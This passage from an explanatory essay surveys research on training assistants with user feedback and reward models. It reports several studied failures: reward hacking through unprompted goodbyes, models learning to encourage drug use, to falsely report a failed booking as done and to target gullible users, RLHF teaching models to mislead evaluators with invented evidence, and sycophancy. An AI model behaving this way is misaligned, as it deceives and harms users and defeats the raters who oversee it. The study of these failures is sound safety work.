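This happened because users often give a heart as they leave a conversation that went well. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one, and P[Love] learned this pattern. The assistant could then raise its score by saying goodbye itself, whether or not the conversation had gone well or even begun. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, presumably because a question keeps a conversation open.

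Han and colleagues list visible reward hacking only for the aggressive version. But the moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, which looks like a milder case of the same hack.

P[Love] did predict hearts, since live users gave more of them. But hearts were only weakly linked to good answers, so a more accurate predictor of hearts would have the same problem. The researchers found the score poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and judged it useful only for improving tone or style.

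They suggest pursuing hearts only among replies that already score highly on helpfulness, which makes helpfulness a constraint instead of one term in a sum. Suppose a user says hello, and both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply asking what the user needs gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for love, while a warm goodbye gets 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the goodbye wins by 0.69 to 0.66. If a reply must reach 0.8 on helpfulness before hearts count, the goodbye is excluded whatever its love score.

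Meta's set-up was looser than this sum because each reward had its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model therefore apparently never scored the replies that training reinforced for earning hearts. A constraint would fix this, and it should still allow a farewell when the user is leaving. But Han and colleagues didn't test one, and it could exclude a bad reply only if the helpfulness model gave that reply a low score.

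### When a few users reward harmful advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when users approve of answers that harm them. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from other language models playing the users. Their algorithm, KTO, learns from single answers labelled good or bad, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because users rarely compare two answers to the same question. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations, which became the training data for the next round.

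The experiment had four settings. In the first, simulated users tempted by drugs, violence or theft talked to a therapy chatbot. In the second, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that failed without the user seeing it. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked political questions. At first, the model almost always behaved well. When the simulated users rewarded bad answers, it learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, claim that the failed booking had gone through, leave out risks and agree with extreme political views.

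Not every real user would reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Background notes described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and only those users rated encouragement highly. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. This earns the most reward because each group gets the answers it approves of.

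Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Filtering.** GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
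- **Safety data.** The researchers mixed in examples from existing safety datasets. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting. They did improve scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The experiment involved no real users, and its designers chose settings where they expected bad advice to be rewarded, so the results don't measure how common such users are. They do show that a model can get a good average rating while treating a small group badly.

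Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later replicated three of these settings in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They used GRPO to train 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with half the simulated users rewarding harmful answers. Larger models exploited those users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings.

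To find out why, the researchers altered the advice setting step by step. Simply telling the model it was a therapist removed the link between model size and exploitation. The link became clearly negative, as in the therapy setting, only after they also removed differences in how the two kinds of user wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they also seem better at noticing from a user's phrasing that the user wants approval.

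The training method probably also matters. Williams and colleagues trained on the highest- and lowest-rated sixteenth of conversations in each round, so a rare harmful answer with a top rating could easily enter the training data. This replication used GRPO to compare five answers to the same prompt, so a model that almost never gives harmful advice would rarely produce any to reinforce. Two models without safety training exploited users in the therapy setting about as much as the smallest chat models did, which suggests that the protection came from safety training rather than size. But Eshuijs and colleagues could not predict how a model would turn out from its answers before training, and most safety benchmarks didn't predict it either. All the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the direction of the effect in leading assistants is unknown.

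### Approval and benefit in real people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both approval and judgment in three experiments with 2,405 people. They first found that 11 widely used models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On posts where a Reddit community had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

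In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. On seven-point scales, those whose chatbot took their side were about 1.0 point more convinced that they were in the right and 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the situation. They also rated its answers about 0.5 points higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Training an assistant on these ratings would push it towards taking the user's side.

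No one knows who was right in those real conflicts. The other two experiments are better evidence that judgment got worse, because participants imagined themselves in disputes where a crowd had already judged their side to be wrong. The effects on judgment were also larger in those experiments. Making the tone friendlier or more neutral did not significantly change these effects, so removing the flattering language while still endorsing the user would probably not help much.

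Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, so some of the difference they found may come from the criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot and followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better understood. But they showed no gain in intellectual humility, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). When another 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was the most objective.

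*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in thumbs ratings from actual use. It examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, though severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed expressed no regret, so even a rating collected much later might have missed the harm. The ratings data are observational and come only from users who chose to leave ratings, and they can't establish why anyone clicked.

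Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing with a stranger. Their ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Compared with people who had no chatbot, its users still moved away from their first inclinations, and their answers became slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, users found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that users were less keen to use it again.

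These results can be reconciled. Investment advice contains information a person can use even if it comes with flattery, whereas someone asking who was right in a quarrel may mostly receive the verdict. People also seem to like agreement only up to a point. User ratings may therefore discourage crude flattery while still rewarding an assistant for taking their side in personal disputes. Even if users on average dislike extra flattery, that would not protect the small minority in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

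### What user feedback is good for

Annotators aren't obviously a better source of feedback than users, because they follow guidelines that a developer wrote and judge requests that aren't theirs. A user knows whether a recipe suits the family or whether an explanation made sense. User feedback also reflects new topics and habits without anyone commissioning a study. An assistant that people find cold or preachy has a real fault, and feeling understood is worth something even when it brings no other benefit.

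User reactions seem safest to use when they prompt a closer look or serve as one check among several. Han and colleagues recommend using P[Love] to catch new versions that users will like less, provided that separate checks cover helpfulness, factuality and safety. The 0.95 correlation is better evidence for that use than for training on the score.

Meta took a similar approach with the characters that people chat to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) built models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes, give a heart or a thumb, or write a comment. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two, continuing and thumbs-up, to help select examples for fine-tuning, and they describe how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning as an open question. Real conversations still supplied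 much of the material, but the main reward came from trained annotators who compared the characters' replies. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, Meta's goal, though spending more time chatting to a character doesn't prove that users benefit either.

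## Training a reward model on human comparisons

The annotators who compared replies for Meta's characters could read only a small share of what a model writes during training, so developers use a reward model to estimate how they would judge the rest. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single score instead of the next token.

### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *RewardBench 2*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

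P(A over B) = exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair of a chosen and a rejected answer, it minimises

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Suppose an annotator compares two replies to the customer with the broken parcel. The half-trained reward model scores the false promise of an instant refund at 1.2 and the honest offer at 0.4, so it predicts that the annotator will choose the promise with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 0.69. If the annotator does, the loss is 0.37, and training slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the annotator chooses the honest offer, the loss is 1.17, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction with a gradient more than twice as large. The size of the gradient is one minus the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice,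 so it is 0.31 for the promise and 0.69 for the honest offer.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result. The reward model therefore learns which reply is better, but not whether either is good enough to send.

We also can't tell from the gap why people chose as they did. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer a brief apology and 30% always prefer a long, warm one. The best-fitting gap is log(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85, in favour of the brief apology. The gap is the same if every annotator finds the choice close and picks the brief apology seven times in ten. In both cases, training pushes the assistant towards brief apologies for everyone, even though 30% of the divided group always prefer long ones.

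The score also leaves out facts that annotators didn't check. An annotator who doesn't look up the refund rules may well choose the false promise, and the reward model will then learn to score such promises highly. Collecting more comparisons won't necessarily help because, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, many different rewards explain any set of comparisons equally well. If the chosen replies are usually both more accurate and longer, a reward model may learn to score accuracy, length or some mixture of the two.

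### How training can mislead the raters

Unchecked facts become a bigger problem once a model trains on people's judgements, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because the model can learn what people fail to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

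The researchers hired 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage as they did so. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after training.

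For the reading task, the researchers trained against two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which is similar to how the students checked them.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
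|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this reading task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General reward model, reading task | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. With the reward model built for the reading task, people did worse than chance. The trained model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't being lazy.

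The time limits probably made the effect larger. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so nobody could check everything in three. But a customer reading a reply about refunds is unlikely to spend more than three minutes checking it. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't measure how often today's leading assistants mislead people this way.

### Length, formatting and confidence

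A reward model can also learn to reward features that people don't value, or give too much weight to ones they value only slightly. Length is the best-known example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted answers from before and after reinforcement learning into groups of similar length. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human comparisons, training raised the average reward by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 within a length group. Nearly all the gain came from longer answers, as the average length grew from 100 tokens to 230.

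They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a longer target length. Language models acting as annotators preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. These annotators may have favored long answers themselves, so both percentages may partly reflect that bias.

Newer reward models don't all favour length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics, where a correct answer can be padded and stay correct. They padded correct answers from about 170 words to about 480 and compared them with wrong answers of ordinary length. An older model picked the correct answer more often when that answer was padded. Several newer ones picked it less often and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct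 one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. On ordinary questions, however, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found a 60.1% preference for the wordier version. A developer therefore has to measure the direction of the bias before correcting it.

Formatting is easier to isolate. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed a single feature, such as bold text, from replies that had it, making 200 pairs for each feature. One open reward model, FsfairX, preferred the bold version 95.5% of the time and the version with a list 68.5% of the time, but the version with emojis only 15% of the time. Adding pairs that favoured lists, which made up only 0.7% of the training data, raised a reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Assistants trained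 on biased reward models used more bold text and lists, especially when training kept sampling new answers from the current model.

People like lists too, so a reward model's preference for them isn't always an error. In the human comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. Reward models' preferences mostly matched people's on lists, but on jargon and vagueness they differed from the majority of human raters' preferences more than half the time. Annotators in the training data had favoured jargon only slightly, choosing it 54.4% of the time when the answers differed, and the reward models seem to have learned a much stronger preference from this.

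Reward models also give higher scores to answers that sound confident, whether or not they are right. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and left the rest unchanged. All five reward models scored a plainly stated wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one by 22.6% on average. Training on these scores would discourage a shop's assistant from admitting that it doesn't know when a refund will arrive. Reward models also tend to favour answers that agree with the user, which needs separate tests.

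### Auditing a reward model

The experiments above suggest how to audit a reward model before training on it. A developer can start by editing one attribute of an answer at a time and seeing how the score changes. But a language model asked to add jargon may also tidy the grammar or drop a detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore have it rewrite the answer with more jargon, then rewrite that version without the jargon, and compare the two rewrites. Because the model has rewritten both, most of the remaining difference should be jargon.

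A program can check that other surface features did not change. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and measures the share of an answer's tokens that also appear in the question. Where lengths still differ, a statistical adjustment can estimate the preference at equal length. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) makes this adjustment in its tests of social bias. Every model it analysed preferred longer options in a test of utilitarian judgement, but adjusting for length changed accuracy by no more than 0.03.

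Editing details that should affect the score is also useful. If changing a returns deadline from 30 days to 90 doesn't change the score, the reward model isn't checking deadlines.

The developer then needs to compare the scores with expert labels kept out of training. For style, the target is the rate at which people prefer the edited version, which may not be 50%. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs per attribute. For facts, the experts need the relevant documents and enough time. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Labels from the same hurried annotators who supplied the training data would contain the same mistakes as the reward model and make it look better than it is.

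Finally, the audit has to include answers from a policy that has been optimised against the reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can certify that a repair to a reward model worked. They construct four starting models for which the reward model, the repair and every test result are identical. After training on the repaired reward, the first model gives better answers with no side effects, the second gives better answers but has a new bias, the third has a new bias without better answers, and the fourth gets worse. An auditor who knew the true quality of every answer in the fixed set still couldn't tell these cases apart, because optimisation favours different answers for each starting model.

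They recommend using the reward model for best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two starting models from different families. The developer should measure quality, length, confidence and sycophancy with and without the repair. For a shop, quality would mean expert verdicts on the optimised replies, since the audit is testing the reward model's own score.

### What benchmark scores predict

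Running this audit on every available reward model is expensive, so developers often choose one by its benchmark score. The best-known early benchmark, RewardBench, tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training with them.

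RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is harder than the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly new ones from real users, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. The researchers also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to each question on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well their chosen answers did on these tests.

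Benchmark scores were much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train an assistant with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. The benchmark identified some poor reward models, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good assistants. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they were built on a different base model than the assistant or trained on different prompts. The researchers therefore advise using a leading reward model's training recipe with one's own base model and data.

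Benchmark accuracy also does not measure the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving the KL penalty, unless the algorithm standardises scores as GRPO does.

Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that reasons before answering, scored 79.5 on RewardBench 2, below the 84.1 of the best conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. But it scored higher in mathematics, 89.8 against 77.6. Reasoning probably helps most where a judge can work out the answer. The PPO experiments used conventional reward models, so they don't show whether a reasoning model's benchmark score predicts the quality of an assistant trained on it. They also show little about tact or good service, because most of the tests measured skills with checkable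 answers. The top-scoring Skywork model is also one of the five that Fein and colleagues found to penalise honest uncertainty.

### Repairing the data or the model

The simplest fix is to change the comparisons, but this can remove much of what the reward model learned. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair that contained bold text or a list, which removed 57% of their pairs.

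They did better by giving the reward model two outputs, a design earlier researchers had used to separate length from quality. One output is meant to capture quality and the other formatting, and the model is trained to predict the annotators' choices from their sum. An extra term in the loss penalises correlation between the quality output and the amount of formatting, which pushes information about formatting into the other output. The developer then trains the assistant on the quality output alone.

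Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterfactual pairs instead. For example, they took pairs in which neither answer had much jargon and rewrote the rejected answer to add jargon. Fein and colleagues changed the finished reward model without retraining it. They averaged its internal activity separately for long and short correct answers, took the difference as a "length direction", and subtracted that direction whenever the model scored an answer.

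| Repair | Effect on the bias | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete pairs with bold text or lists | Preference for bold 89.0% → 49.0%, for lists 92.5% → 52.5% | Hard chat comparisons 71.4% → 64.4% |
| Separate formatting output | Preference for bold 89.0% → 50.5%, for lists 92.5% → 53.0% | Hard chat comparisons 71.4% → 72.8% |
| Counterfactual pairs | Disagreement with people 39.4% → 32.5% | RewardBench about the same |
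| Subtract the length direction | Average correlation with length, within prompts, 0.10 → 0.04 | RewardBench 2 70.1% → 69.3% |

Counterfactual pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with people most for vagueness, by 22.8 points, and jargon, by 17.1. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models hadn't favoured either of these two features more than people did, so the extra pairs overcorrected. This may be partly because the rewritten answer was already the worse of the two, so the models learned to treat the feature as a sign of a bad answer rather than as irrelevant.

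Subtracting a direction also worked for hedging. The repaired reward models still preferred direct answers on questions they had judged correctly, but preferred hedged answers on those they had got wrong. Subtraction didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users' mistakes also reduced agreement with users who were right.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. Answers shortened from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Neither changed noticeably in training without the penalty. Confidence probably rose because hedges take up tokens and earn little reward, so the model drops them first. But accuracy fell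 much more than confidence rose, and some of that loss may come from having less room to work out an answer.

A poor choice of measurement can hide such failures. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that trend. Across all answers, the average correlation with length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three had a stronger length bias than before. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on repairs, and none had enough evidence to show that its repair removed a bias without creating another. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve reported better answers after optimisation but didn't track other biases adequately, and the remaining 13 didn't measure quality after optimisation.

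None of these repairs would teach a reward model that the shop doesn't give instant refunds. For that, annotators need the refund rules and enough time to check each reply against them. When Wen and colleagues based the reward on correctness instead of an imitation of human judgement, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

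## Testing whether a reward favours agreement over correction

A customer tells a shop's assistant, "I'm fairly sure I have 90 days to return this", when the rules allow 30. Whether training makes the assistant agree more often, rather than correct the customer, depends on how the reward scores the two kinds of answer. Researchers have worked out how raters' choices lead to a bias towards agreement in the trained assistant, which they haven't done for most other biases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the fullest account. The paper counts as sycophantic any answer that endorses a false belief the user has stated or implied, so agreeing with a customer who has the deadline right doesn't count.

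### How optimisation multiplies agreement

When training maximises reward with a KL penalty, the ideal policy has a simple form. Each answer's probability becomes

new probability = starting probability × exp(k × reward) ÷ Z

Here k is the strength of optimisation and equals 1 ÷ β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. Shapira and colleagues instead use β for the strength itself. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this policy.

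Suppose the starting model agrees with the customer's figure of 90 days in 30% of its answers. The reward is 1 for each answer that agrees and 0.5 for each correction, and the strength is 2.

| Answer | Starting share | Reward | exp(2 × reward) | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 30% | 1 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 54% |
| Corrects | 70% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.90 | 46% |

Agreement rises from 30% to about 54%, although the reward still gives corrections a positive score. The general rule is

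change in agreement = Cov(agreement, exp(k × reward)) ÷ Z

where agreement is 1 or 0 and the covariance is taken over the starting model's own answers. Agreement therefore rises when the agreeing answers that the model already gives tend to have the larger weights. With only two kinds of answer, this becomes

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) ÷ Z

where p is the starting rate of agreement and each M is the average weight in that group. In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72) ÷ 4.12, or 0.24.

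The factor p × (1 − p) means that a model which almost never agrees with false claims changes little at first. This effectively eliminates the amplification, as Shapira and colleagues say, but only under moderate optimisation. A model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time rises to 2.7% at an optimisation strength of 2, and to 60% at a strength of 10. GRPO may take a long time to reach 60%, because with four answers per prompt and a 1% rate, only about one group in 25 contains an agreeing answer to reinforce.

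The mean reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections. When optimisation is weak, the change is roughly k × p × (1 − p) × this gap. In the example, the gap is 0.5, and the approximation gives a rise of 21 points instead of the exact 24. The gap is easy to estimate before training, so it is a natural first test of a reward.

Best-of-n works similarly but uses each answer's rank instead of its score. In the example, it returns an agreeing answer whenever any of the n answers agrees, which happens 76% of the time for n = 4 and 94% for n = 8. These figures would be the same if agreement scored 0.51 instead of 1. A tiny but consistent preference for agreement can therefore greatly increase agreement under best-of-n, while it would barely affect KL-penalised training.

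### From raters' choices to the reward gap

A reward model learns the gap between two answers' scores from raters' comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time. In the example, this fairly mild preference is enough to move the assistant from agreeing 30% of the time to agreeing more than half the time.

Shapira and colleagues find the gap for a prompt by pairing every agreeing answer with every correction. For each pair, they convert the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, log(P ÷ (1 − P)), and then average over all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters perfectly and there is unlimited data, this average equals the mean reward gap.

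The gap averages log-odds, so it can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 80% of the agreeing answers are polite and plausible, and raters prefer each of them to a correction 70% of the time. The other 20% invent an absurd rule to support the customer, and raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 56% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are +0.85 for the plausible answers and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so the average is −0.24. The reward model scores agreement lower on average because fitting the near-certain losses requires very low scores for the absurd answers.

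This reward can still increase agreement even though the gap is negative. Very weak optimisation would lower agreement slightly, as the gap predicts. At a strength of 2, however, agreement rises from 30% to 65%, because the absurd answers almost disappear and the plausible ones become more common. Shapira and colleagues warn that a few very high-scoring answers can cause this kind of reversal. A developer who plans to optimise hard should therefore compare the two groups' averages of exp(k × reward) at the intended strength, as well as their mean rewards.

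Real preferences also don't fit Bradley–Terry exactly. The researchers construct a case with four answers in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They prove that the gap must be positive if the raters' bias is large enough relative to the reward model's errors on these pairs.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

The best-known evidence that human raters favour agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices collected by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful. They then used a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive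 features, though not always the top one.

The effect was small. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. A 56% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.24, which in the example would raise agreement from 30% to 41%. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and an answer that corrects a false belief is usually more truthful than one that agrees with it, so the two effects oppose each other.

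Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test whether a reward favours agreement over correction. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The drop from 95% also suggests that much of the apparent preference for agreement came from low scores for curt answers.

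More recent work weakens the idea that raters broadly reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored answers in three preference datasets on how far they agreed with the user, and labelled whether the user's claim was valid. The margin below is how often the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus how often the less agreeable one was.

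| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the person is right. A reward model trained on many valid claims may still learn to reward agreement whether or not the claim is valid. Chatbot Arena's large margin in favour of agreeing with invalid moral claims is harder to justify.

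Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so this margin fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues. They expect rewards to be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will tend to favour an answer that repeats it. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and HH-RLHF has the larger overall margin. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up data should be especially prone to this bias, since the person who asked always gives the rating and users tend to like an assistant that sides with them.

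### Measuring the gap in reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap with questions from two general-knowledge benchmarks, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and some mathematical ones. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested an answer. In others, the user challenged the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A language model answered each prompt 64 times when instructed to support the user and 64 times when instructed to be accurate. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

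Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged the assistant, and was similar for all three reward models. The rewards favoured correction on most prompts, so whether training makes an assistant agree more or correct more depends heavily on which prompts the developer uses.

The researchers next tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and used best-of-n on a different language model's answers. As n grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. They used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the answers, so this result is partly true by construction. The test also showed that a gap measured on answers one model was instructed to write held for another model's ordinary answers. The researchers also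 found that a public model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting model. This is consistent with the theory, but they had not trained the model on the rewards they measured.

The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than it looks. The instruction to support the user probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers didn't control for length or warmth. Some prompts also had little to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. In one of the prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts count towards the total, some of the positive gaps come from rewarding an assistant for rightly agreeing.

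Fein and colleagues avoided that problem by testing right and wrong suggestions separately. They kept only questions that each reward model answered correctly when the user suggested no answer, then measured how often the model preferred the answer the user suggested.

| Reward model | Prefers the user's wrong answer | Prefers the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
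| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

A developer needs both columns to judge a reward. AllenAI-Llama-8B scores very well when users are right, but it also favours agreement in most cases when they are wrong. A reward that always favoured contradiction would score perfectly in the first column, where users are wrong, but it would be useless because it would also favour contradicting users who are right.

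To run the same test, the shop would use true and false customer claims about deadlines, refunds and orders, and sample answers from the model it intends to train. Answers that agree with the customer should match those that correct the customer in length and tone, as in any audit of a reward model.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the gap is positive, the obvious remedy is to subtract something from the reward of agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues derive how much. They require that the trained policy agree with false claims no more often than the starting model does, and among all such policies they find the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced. Training reaches it if the reward for agreeing with a false claim falls by

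penalty = (1 ÷ k) × log(M_agree ÷ M_correct)

or by zero if that is negative. In the example, the penalty is ½ × log(7.39 ÷ 2.72), which is 0.5. Agreeing answers then score 0.5, the same as corrections, and agreement returns to 30%. The penalty doesn't change the ranking among corrections, so training can still favour the clearer and kinder ones.

The formula prevents training from making sycophancy worse, but it doesn't reduce the 30% the model started with. A shop that wants fewer false promises about deadlines needs a larger penalty. In the example, subtracting 1.5 would cut agreement to about 5%.

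A separate penalty for each prompt would require scoring many answers to each prompt, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all false claims. This penalty holds the average rate of agreement at its starting level, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

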